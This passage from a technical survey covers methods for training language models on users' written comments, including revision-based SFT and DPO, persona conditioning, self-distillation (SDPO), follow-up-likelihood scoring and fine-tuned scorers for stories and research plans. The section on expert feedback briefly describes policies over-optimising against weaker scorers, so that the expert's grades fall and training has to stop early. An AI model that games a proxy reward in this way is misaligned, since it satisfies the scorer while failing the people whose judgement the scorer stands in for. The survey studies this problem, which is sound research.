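The comments made more difference on held-out WildChat conversations, where Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained without user feedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. When the judge could read the summary of what the user wanted, the wins rose to 50.8%. Still, this is evidence about users in general. Shi and colleagues say they are after the preferences most people share, and they picked test cases whose preferences resembled those of similar requests, which would have left out anyone with unusual tastes.

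Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only whether each comment was positive or negative, without generating a revised answer. They had an open model, Mixtral, search LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations, for their five classes of feedback, and it extracted 173,859 comments. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, 58 of its 134 extractions were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real comments. About fifteen in sixteen of the extracted comments were negative, but the first round of training was SFT only on answers that users had praised. There were 8,448 of these, and the engineer's complaint would not have been used.

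GPT-4 preferred the trained version of Mistral 7B to the original in 78% of comparisons, but the original had not been trained to chat. Training on the same number of answers picked at random from the collection gave 75%, so choosing answers that users had praised added only about three points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then added answers that users had called wrong, using KTO, a method that trains on single answers labelled good or bad. This added another one to four points, depending on the judge.

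### Using each person's history

Training on these datasets takes no account of who wrote each comment. Jin and colleagues collected each WildChat user's conversations and had a language model summarise that person's preferences in a short persona. When the user asked for changes, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rewrote the answer accordingly. They then trained the same model by DPO on the rewritten and original answers, with the persona in the prompt. In the earlier notation, ρ(y) becomes log π(y | x, p) − log π_ref(y | x, p), where p is the persona. One policy serves all 1,268 users, and the persona indicates whose tastes to follow. Training on the same amount of data from only ten users worked less well.

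The control was a model trained on answers written from scratch, without the user's comment or the first answer. An LLM judge then read each test user's past conversations and chose whether a trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original suited that user better. The table shows how often the judge chose the trained model's answer.

| Model | No persona in the prompt | Persona in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
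| Llama before training | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Trained on rewrites from scratch | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by comments | 54.6% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting, with or without comments. The comments added only two points when the model had no persona at test time, but eight when it had one. The untrained model barely benefited from a persona, so the policy seems to have learned from the comments how to use a description of a person. That is useful, but the prompt still has to supply the preferences themselves. The scores in the last column may also be inflated, since the judge inferred what the user was like from the same conversations used to create the persona.

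Ten people each judged 50 conversation turns and preferred the model trained on comments to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. They were reading other people's conversations, so they could only guess what the users would have liked.

Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama, to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing. The users' comments therefore refer to answers that are no longer in the data. If Llama's answer to the engineer was already short, her comment "Too long" would be wrong about it, and the rewrite might cut something she needed.

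Jin and colleagues also filtered the rewrites. They dropped any that a reward model, shown the persona, scored below the original, and they screened for general quality. Training improved the judge's overall verdicts by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 points without it. Real comments are clearly noisy, but the noise that Jin and colleagues list includes signals "misaligned with common expectations", and those are the signals worth learning from when a user has uncommon tastes.

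They also tried ranking answers instead of rewriting them, which can be done even for requests that drew no comment. Llama generated 64 answers to each request, the reward model scored them given the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. The resulting policy won 61.0% of the comparisons for fit with the user, even without a persona in its prompt. When the reward model had no persona either, the policy won 52.7%. Some of this could come from tastes that most users share. In Jin and colleagues' sample, for example, 84.5% of users preferred a serious, formal tone.

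### Prompting for the comment one hopes to receive

Other methods, which need no reviser, train the model on answers paired with the comments they received, so that it learns which answers go with which comments. To get a good answer after training, the operator puts a favourable comment in the prompt, as though the user had already written it.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called ALT, which mainly trains the model to make each answer more probable given the prompt and the feedback on that answer. After each round, the model writes new answers with the desired feedback in its prompt, and these answers then receive feedback too. In one test, summaries were sorted by a reward model's scores into five groups, labelled from "Excellent" to "Horrible". When prompted with "Excellent", the trained model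 matched ordinary reinforcement learning with about a sixth as many training prompts. An earlier method that marked the groups with newly invented tokens won only 36% of comparisons with reinforcement learning, which suggests that ALT benefited from what the model had already learned about the label words.

Those labels contain no more information than the scores behind them. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced them with free comments written by GPT-3.5, training did not improve the model. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, which they suggest made its comments a poor training signal. A more consistent commenter might therefore do better, but comments from thousands of people who disagree could cause the same problem.

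Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, make the case for keeping the full text. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both come out as a score of 0.8, they argue, though they describe very different answers. Their feedback-conditional policy aims at

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

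where π_ref is again the original model's policy, and p(c | x, y) is the probability that answer y to prompt x draws comment c. This is Bayes' rule, and it favours answers that would be likely to receive the comment. Suppose the model gives the engineer four kinds of answer, and the operator prompts it with the comment "Just right":

| Kind of answer | Original probability | Chance that she replies "Just right" | New probability |
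|---|---|---|---|
| Long and basic | 60% | 1% | 11% |
| Long and advanced | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| Short and basic | 15% | 5% | 14% |
| Short and advanced | 5% | 60% | 56% |

The chance of the short, advanced answer rises from 5% to 56%. The model learns the chances in the third column from examples of answers and comments, so nobody has to calculate them.

Those examples will contain very little praise, though, since users seldom write any. Luo and colleagues expect the model to combine mixed comments to work out what would earn praise, just as an image generator can draw a banana surfing without ever having seen one. They also add rounds in which the model answers with praise in its prompt and learns from the comments on those answers. In pilot experiments, their method matched or beat both fine-tuning on high-scoring answers and a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

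The formula has no term for the user, which is a problem for personalisation. The engineer writes "just right" after short answers, while another user writes it after long ones. A policy trained on everyone's comments would learn which answers usually get that comment, unless the prompt also identified the user.

### What happens to the engineer's comment

The table shows what each method would keep from her one complaint.

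| Method | What the trainer keeps | What the trainer discards |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a revision | Her question and the revised answer | The original answer and her comment |
| DPO on a pair | Her question and both answers | Her reasons for disliking the first |
| Good or bad label | Her question, the original answer and "bad" | Everything in the comment except the verdict |
| Training conditioned on the comment | Her question, the original answer and the comment | Nothing, but there is no better answer to learn from |

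A reviser can also make changes the user didn't ask for. Suppose it cuts the definition of an index and shortens the answer to 200 words, as she wanted, but also turns the paragraphs into bullet points, drops an SQL example, and closes with an offer of further help. SFT makes the bullet points and the offer more probable along with the brevity. DPO also pushes the policy away from the SQL example, which she liked but didn't mention in her comment, because only the rejected answer contains one.

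With more users, the policy could become more likely to learn the reviser's habits than the users' requests, because the requests differ and partly cancel out, whereas the habits run through all the revisions. Some of the reviser's additions are deliberate, as when Shi and colleagues told the model to be safe when it wrote the preferred answers, to stop it from following harmful requests. Measuring what the comment contributes requires having the same model rewrite the answers without it, as Scheurer and colleagues and Jin and colleagues did in their controls. Researchers still disagree about whether a comment's content helps at all once training is over.

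Just labeling the answer "bad" needs no reviser, but it penalizes the whole answer, including its correct diagnosis of the slow query, unless the trainer can work out which words the comment was about. Conditioning the model on the comment avoids both problems, but the operator then has to make up the praise the user would give.

### A model that writes the comments

In the closest test of personalisation, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) trained one model to write feedback in place of users and another to learn from it. They tested this system, VAC, on LaMP-QA, a benchmark of questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a profile of the same person's earlier questions, usually a hundred or more; a narrative in which the person describes the situation and what they want to know; and a list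 of points, drawn from the narrative, that a good answer should cover.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy answers the question after reading the ten most relevant entries in the profile.
2. The feedback model reads the question, those entries, the narrative and the answer, and writes 16 different comments.
3. The policy revises its answer once for each comment. An LLM judge scores the revisions against the list of points, and the feedback model trains on the comment that led to the best one.
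4. The improved feedback model comments on the policy's answers, the policy revises them, and SFT teaches it to give the revised answers straight away.

After three rounds, the policy works without the feedback model. Its input still includes the profile, but never the narrative or the list. Both models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the answers covered the points on the list.

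| Method | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.313 | 0.458 | 0.477 | 0.416 |
| Another person's profile | 0.255 | 0.383 | 0.404 | 0.347 |
| The person's own profile | 0.340 | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.428 |
| Own profile, with a plan written first | 0.352 | 0.482 | 0.524 | 0.453 |
| Own profile, after SFT on the best-scoring answers | 0.358 | 0.462 | 0.507 | 0.442 |
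| VAC | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 0.469 |

VAC had the best average, about 4% above the planning method, and answered in roughly half the time. It came third on arts questions. Two human annotators compared its answers with the planning method's on 100 questions, preferring VAC in 44% and the planning method in 23%. They judged by the narrative and the list, so this confirms that VAC covered more of what the person had asked for, but not that the person would have liked the answer.

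Training the feedback model helped in all three subject areas, and larger feedback models gave better results. SFT on the revisions generally did as well as DPO or better, whereas Jin and colleagues found DPO clearly superior. Salemi and Zamani suggest that the original and revised answers become so similar in later rounds that DPO pushes apart the probabilities of nearly identical texts. In Jin and colleagues' data, the rejected answers were ones that users had wanted changed, so they probably differed more from the preferred answers.

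Salemi and Zamani present the 6% advantage over SFT on the best-scoring answers as evidence that a model can learn more from language than from a number. Both methods drew on the narrative, but the scoring method could use it only to choose among 16 answers the policy had already written, while the feedback model could use it to identify what was missing from the policy's answers. The result shows that comments can add useful information to training when their writer has a full account of what the person wants and has practised writing comments the policy can use. The engineer's eight words contain much less information. The training data also contain only one question per person, so the policy learned to use profiles in general, and any information it has about a particular user comes from the profile in its prompt.

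In one of their examples, a feedback model goes beyond the user's request. Someone slowly simmering stock from turkey bones and other leftovers asked how to tell when it was done, given that cooking times vary with the method and the type of bone. The feedback model sensibly suggested clearer signs that the stock was ready, but it also suggested separate sections and a timeline for chicken, beef and turkey bones. The revised answer added a bulleted breakdown, with up to 12 hours for beef, and the policy was trained on it as if it were the answer the cook had wanted.

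## Training a model to answer as if it had already read the comment

Training a model on a revised answer also teaches it whatever the reviser added. One way to avoid this is to use only the model's old answer. When the engineer's comment is in the prompt, the model assigns different probabilities to the words of that answer. The trainer can then adjust the weights until the model assigns those probabilities without the comment.

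### Moving a prompt into the weights

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, describe the general technique, called context distillation. It uses one model as both teacher and student, with the same starting weights. The teacher receives a request preceded by instructions, and the student receives the request with few or none of those instructions. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. For the engineer, the teacher's prompt might begin "Keep answers short and skip the basics". The trainer would need many requests to train on, but no comments on the answers.

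Snell and colleagues tested this with an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks. With instructions and four examples in its prompt, the model scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Without them it scored 9.0, because the prompt no longer specified the task. Distillation raised this lower score to 34.7, closing about three quarters of the gap, and cut the number of tokens the model had to process by a factor of 11.

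They also distilled explanations of why example answers were right or wrong. The student tended to gain most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher most (a correlation of 0.75), and some tasks didn't benefit at all. So if a model can't use a comment in its prompt, distilling the comment probably won't help either. The student also normally can't outscore the teacher, so context distillation alone gives no reason to expect a trained model to beat a prompted one.

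Context distillation needs a text that applies to every request. But the engineer's comment is a reply to one answer, and "Too long" means little without an answer to describe.

### Rereading the old answer

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, adapted the idea to feedback on a single attempt. When a model's program crashes, they show the model the error message and compute how probable each token of the program would have been if the model had seen the message first. Tokens that become less probable are likely to be where the mistake is. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for a strong form of reinforcement learning that used only a score.

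In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) replaced the error message with the user's next message. Suppose the model answers request x with y, and the user replies with o. The trainer adds o to the original prompt, describes it there as a future user message, and tells the model to use it as guidance. The model doesn't write a second answer. It only computes new probabilities for the tokens of the first one, which together form the hindsight distribution. Each token yᵢ then gets an advantage:

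$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here y_{<i} stands for the tokens before yᵢ. Training makes tokens more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

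| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the negative advantage is on the comma, where the model continued when it should have stopped. After the comma, "water is wet" is a natural continuation with or without the complaint, so the probabilities of those words hardly change. The advantages add up to about −3.0, so the whole answer is only a twentieth as probable when the model has seen the complaint.

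The same training can also be written as a distillation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The bar means that the hindsight distribution is held fixed during each update. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the comment. The loss covers every token the model could have written at each position, including the marker that would have ended the answer after "YES". Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the tokens in the answer, which is simpler and gives the same update on average if the model being trained wrote the answer.

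For the 700-word answer to the engineer, this method should make the opening of the lesson on indexes less probable and leave the probability of the slow-query diagnosis unchanged, whereas a "bad" label would penalise both. The hindsight distribution can still reflect the model's own habits, however. If the model tends to respond to complaints about length with bullet points, the distribution will favour bullet points too.

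Kleine Buening and colleagues also plotted the advantages for 24 exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative values. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the values stayed close to zero. Some changes of subject produced slightly positive values, so the method can treat an unrelated message as mild approval.

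### Does this maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues relate the advantage of a whole answer to the user's hidden reward r(x, y), the value she places on it:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

If Z were constant, training on replies would amount to maximising the user's reward without anyone having to measure it. The appendix derives the result from three assumptions, which the paper itself describes as idealised:

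1. The user sends reply o with a probability proportional to p(o | x) exp(r(x, y, o)). The first factor is how common the reply is for that request in general, and r(x, y, o) is what she gets out of sending it after answer y.
2. The reward of an answer is the average of r(x, y, o) over the replies she might send.
3. A model that has seen the reply behaves like a Bayesian observer, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) p(o | x, y).

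Even then, the equation holds only on average over her possible replies. Z(x, y) makes the probabilities in the first assumption add up to one. Unlike the similar term in DPO, it depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel when two answers are compared. Instead, it cancels part of the reward. Suppose the engineer values a short answer five points more than a long one, whatever she types next. Then r and log Z are both five higher for the short answer, and her preference for it has no effect on the advantage, which reflects only differences between her possible replies.

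Under these assumptions, an answer's average advantage is the KL divergence between the distribution of replies to that answer and the distribution of replies across all the answers the model might give to the request. It can't be negative, even for an answer that reliably draws complaints. Suppose the model is equally likely to give a short answer, which gets the reply "Perfect" 90% of the time and "Too long" 10% of the time, or a long answer, for which those percentages are swapped. Each answer has an average advantage of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so training would not favor the short answer, even though the user prefers it.

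Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, reached a similar conclusion studying code, science questions and tool use. Given the Bayesian assumption, they prove that the advantages of an answer's tokens add up to the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the feedback, which measures how much easier the feedback is to predict given the answer. The total can therefore be high for an answer that makes a complaint much easier to predict. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) derives the same identity.

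The method avoids this problem because models don't use complaints as the third assumption requires. A Bayesian observer who read "I said YES or NO only" would infer that the answer had probably been wordy, and would raise the probability of the comma. Luo and colleagues train their feedback-conditional policy toward the same formula, which is why the operator has to prompt it with praise. SDPO instead prompts the model to use the message as guidance, and a model trained to follow instructions lowers the probability of the comma. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why SDPO works, and the case for the method rests on its results.

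Shen and colleagues tested one consequence of the Bayesian assumption. On multiple-choice questions, they told a model in turn that the answer was A, B, C and D, and checked whether its original probabilities for the four letters were a weighted average of the four sets it gave after these hints. Qwen3-8B passed on all 100 questions. But it followed the hints almost completely, and any model that does this will pass with nearly any starting probabilities. A hint that gives the answer is also very different from a complaint about an answer.

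They also found that, on a coding task, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Subtracting from each token's credit part of what it would get on an unrelated problem raised the average score from 66.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8 to 68.2 for another small model, OLMo-3-7B. This correction might harm personalisation, because a user's standing preference for short, plain answers should affect the same phrases whatever the question.

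### What a model can learn from a comment it will not see

After training, the model has to answer without seeing the comment. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a version of SDPO's loss with the two distributions swapped, the best the student can do is match the teacher's probabilities averaged over everything the teacher might have been shown. With SDPO's own order, the best compromise is a geometric average of those probabilities.

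This loss is small if all the comments come from the engineer and she always wants the same thing, since each comment is much like the last. If the trainer adds a beginner who keeps asking what an index is, the model's answers end up somewhere between what the two users want. The loss is greater still for comments about the facts of one request, such as "No, I meant the orders table," because nothing in a new question would let the model anticipate them.

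Studies of reasoning tasks have found that this gap can harm training. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports that SDPO's performance peaks early, then gradually declines as the student starts to learn accidental links between questions and information it can't see. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes experiments where giving the teacher extra information lowered scores by up to 17% in models that reason before answering. The teacher in such work often sees a solution, which the student can memorise, while a preference for short answers gives the student much less to memorise.

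The content of the feedback matters too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that giving the teacher a critique matched to the steps of the model's reasoning beat giving it a reference solution by 5.27 points. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that raw feedback was not enough when the model made only one attempt at each task, because it often showed that the attempt had failed but not why. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, and a comment like "That's incorrect" also doesn't explain what went wrong.

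### Results from real conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Shi and colleagues had filtered for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of the conversations contained a follow-up message, and these yielded about 50,000 combinations of request, answer and reply. The comments came from real people, but the researchers pooled them, and the tests measured general quality rather than fit with any one user. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the next two columns come from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

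| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Maths and coding | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

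The gains are mostly small, apart from Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. That model also had the only clear loss, 1.2 points on maths and coding, and was the one on which the researchers had tuned the learning rate. They suggest that the method works best when a model can already make good use of a follow-up message. Hübotter and colleagues' results support this, since larger models gained more on code, but the largest gain in this table was for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model.

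Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, without filtering for feedback. The model still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 on IFEval, roughly half as much as before, but lost 0.6 on maths and coding. Such a small loss is encouraging, given how messy real conversations are.

Another model, usually an older one, had written the answers in these conversations, so SDPO might just have been teaching the new models to copy them. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same answers by SFT. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. This rules out copying as the source of the gains, but doesn't show that they came from what users had written. Showing that would also require training on replies taken from unrelated conversations. This control matters because *What Does Privileged Information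 Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites studies of self-distillation in which models improved even though the teacher's extra text didn't contain the solution to the problem.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with SDPO in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, where they used it as a baseline for their own variant, which splits each comment into parts. They trained on comments from simulated users and tested on new requests. Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 49.17 to 49.56, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.81 to 48.69.

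### Results from simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users in their personalisation experiments. In the first, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly answers. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, received this profile and wrote the user's replies, with instructions to be brief and comment only on what the profile covered. Qwen3-8B also used the profile to judge the trained model's answers against the original model's on 256 new prompts, seeing each pair in both orders.

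The trained model's win rate passed 85% after 50 interactions and 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so this took about three and twelve updates, respectively. The researchers also gave the untrained Qwen3-4B a description of the desired style in its prompt. The trained model matched and sometimes beat this prompted version, both here and with other combinations of the same three traits. The researchers suggest that a model trained on interactions can learn preferences that are hard to express in a prompt.

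The experiment can't establish that. Qwen3-8B wrote the comments from the profile, so they contained no facts about the user that the profile lacked. They could, however, show how short a summary had to be for Qwen3-8B to call it "concise", and Qwen3-8B was also the judge. The trained model could learn the judge's preferences from up to 200 reactions, while the prompted model had none. The judge was also instructed to ignore factual correctness, so a summary could win by being short and chatty even if it got the post wrong.

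An operator would want the model to learn what a real person means by "concise" from her reactions. The result makes it plausible that training can do this, but only she could confirm it. The result does show that a few updates can put a simple style preference into the weights, and that by this judge's standards the effect is at least as strong as describing the style to a 4-billion-parameter model. Real users would probably also give less usable feedback. Li and colleagues had a language model check the first comment on each task, and it found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% with real ones.

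In another experiment, the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, for instance from concise and casual to detailed and professional. Qwen3-4B soon reversed what it had learned. This is useful if the engineer changes her mind, but a run of atypical comments could also quickly undo a preference she still holds.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each and more varied prompts. They found Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B too unreliable to play the user and the judge here, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both roles. Qwen3-8B kept the earlier preferences as it learned later ones. However, the researchers had chosen compatible preferences. The profiles they list for users of this kind include a dislike of emojis, a dislike of filler praise, and a wish for short, plain text. All three favour plainer answers, so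 training on one may well reinforce the others.

In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training with newer small models and a different judge. Their simulated users commented on one or two style preferences after each answer. Over 250 interactions, the trained models won an average of 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons with the untrained ones, which had the earlier exchanges in their prompts. The win rate was less steady than in the original experiments, and in several runs it declined as the history grew.

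Hwang and colleagues' own method has the model write down what it has inferred about the user, with a confidence score for each point, and keeps these notes in the prompt during and after training. They compared the trained models with untrained ones that also wrote and used such notes. One test used 624 simulated users with fixed tastes in flights, so the researchers could check each prediction against the user's actual choice instead of relying on an LLM judge. The untrained models predicted the choice correctly 42.0% to 47.9% of the time, and the trained ones 62.3% to 76.0%. This is better evidence that training can improve on prompting alone. But one model served all 624 users, so, like Salemi and Zamani's system, it still relied on its prompt for information about each person's tastes.

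## Using comments to train the model that scores answers

Most of the methods so far learn only from answers that drew a comment, and the engineer comments on few of hers. An operator can get more out of each comment by training a reward model on it, which can then score as many new answers as reinforcement learning requires. That can be more than any user could read. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used on the order of 100,000 scored answers to get the best short stories they could from a small model. A reward model trained on a few thousand comments can take the reader's place, provided its scores still match the reader's judgments after the policy has changed.

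### From the tone of a comment to its content

The earliest version of this idea used little more than the tone of a comment. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Only a human teacher could see how much each kind of shape was worth, and the teacher sent the learner a message after each round. A program measured how positive or negative the message was, worked out which features it was about, and fitted

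$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w, \sigma^2)$$

Here ζ is the sentiment, f marks the features the message refers to, and the weights w are the values the teacher places on each feature. "I think Yellow is bad" had a sentiment of −16 and lowered only the weight on yellow. "Not a good move" had a sentiment of −10 and lowered the weights on everything the robot had just collected.

With 47 new teachers, the best version of the program earned 42.8% of the maximum score, close to human learners' 44.3%. It did this partly by assuming that features the teacher didn't mention weren't worth having. That assumption works in a game with a few colours and shapes, but applied to the engineer's complaint, it would count against the SQL example, which she liked and had no reason to mention.

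A single sentiment also can't represent a comment like "the start is good, but the end is bad". In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) had a language model read the whole comment and label individual steps as good or bad. Their 26 participants knew the right path across a grid and criticised an agent's attempts to find it. After four comments, the agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5% of runs, compared with none when it learned from sentiment or from choices between two attempts.

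It also never did so with free comments until the researchers told people how to write them. One participant had written "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent could see neither the path nor the star. The instructions asked people to name positions and to avoid comparisons with earlier attempts. A chatbot's operator can't expect users to read such instructions, but the problem should be smaller in chat, where the user and the model can see the same text.

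After a single comment, the agent did better than one given the correct label for every step it had taken. People could tell the agent about places it hadn't been, which labels for its own steps couldn't cover. Similarly, if the engineer writes "Start with the query plan", she tells the model what to do differently, which a score for its old answer couldn't convey.

### Scoring an answer by the reply it would get

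Another approach is to ask how likely a satisfied reply would be. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* explains the method, which needs a set F⁺ of satisfied replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and a set F⁻ of dissatisfied ones. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) gives answer y to prompt x the score

$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x, y)$$

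where p(f | x, y) is the probability that a language model, playing the user, would write reply f. Suppose each set contains one reply. After the 700-word answer, the satisfied reply has a probability of 0.001 and the dissatisfied one 0.004, so the score is log(0.001/0.004), or −1.39. After a short, advanced answer the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.001, and the score is +1.10. Because the formula subtracts the dissatisfied replies, an answer can't score well merely by making a complaint easy to predict, which was a weakness in the theory behind SDPO.

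Without further training, Llama 3 8B used this score to pick the preferred answer 66.4% of the time, averaged over eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning it to write feedback raised the figure to 71.0%. The researchers then had the same model write several answers to each prompt and used DPO to train it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2% with the original scorer and to 34.2% with the fine-tuned one.

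No users took part, however. The researchers wrote the stock replies, and GPT-3.5 produced the training feedback by rewriting evaluators' remarks in the first person. The score therefore estimates how pleased a typical user would sound. To make the score personal, an operator would have to fine-tune the scorer on the engineer's own replies, so that "Too long" became more likely after long answers.

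*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did use real replies, about 186,000 of them from WildChat, but only to sort them into four levels of satisfaction and train a scorer to predict the level. DPO with this scorer raised Llama 3.1 8B from 33.1% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 37.9% for a scorer trained on conventional preference pairs. So satisfaction levels alone can train a good scorer of general quality, and any case for using the rest of the comment has to show a benefit beyond that.

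Two of their other findings matter for matching an individual's preferences. Given the same amount of data, they got a better scorer when the data came from ten times as many users. That helps an operator who wants to please the average user, but a scorer meant to match the engineer's tastes has to learn them from her. Also, 572 of the 186,000 comments were complaints from users whose requests the chatbot had rightly refused, and they corrected the labels on these. Without that correction, the scorer's accuracy on tests where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, so a few hundred similar comments were enough to reverse its judgements on one kind of request.

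### Stories, research plans and a stand-in for the expert

Ye and Benton wanted to make the most of an expert who can judge answers well but has time to read only a few. In one of their two tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then scored the answer from 0 to 100. In both tasks, the scorer started as a copy of the model learning the task, so it was much weaker than the expert.

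The training went in a cycle:

1. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's current answers and use them to improve the scorer.
2. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to increase the scorer's scores.
3. Stop before the policy over-optimises, or soon after.
4. Collect critiques of the new answers, update the scorer and continue.

When the feedback went into the scorer's prompt, Ye and Benton had the expert grade about 100 answers at regular intervals and stopped when the expert's grades fell. Fine-tuned scorers lasted longer, so they updated those on a fixed schedule, every 250 to 800 training steps.

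They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). If J is the expert's average score for a policy's answers, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{ceiling}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

The ceiling comes from training on the expert's scores throughout, which takes far more grading than a human expert could do. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points on stories and 18 points on research plans. A method that raised the story average by 31 points would therefore have a PGR of 31/39, or about 80%.

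| Use of the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None: the scorer has only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the policy's prompt, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Adding guidance to the scorer's prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning the scorer on critiques and scores | 80–100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the scorer on critiques alone | about 80% | not tested |

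Putting feedback in the scorer's prompt helped on stories. The most successful form was a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for awarding points. The expert model wrote it after comparing its own grading of ten stories with the scorer's. Most of the gain came in the first round, and later rubrics hardly helped. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against a scorer, the scorer's judgement becomes harder to correct through its prompt. On research plans, the rubric did no better than leaving the scorer unchanged.

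Fine-tuning worked much better but required more feedback. On stories, 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 in each later round closed the whole gap, while 3,000 at the start and 1,500 in each later round closed about 80% of it. With few critiques, fine-tuning reduced the scorer's agreement with the expert.

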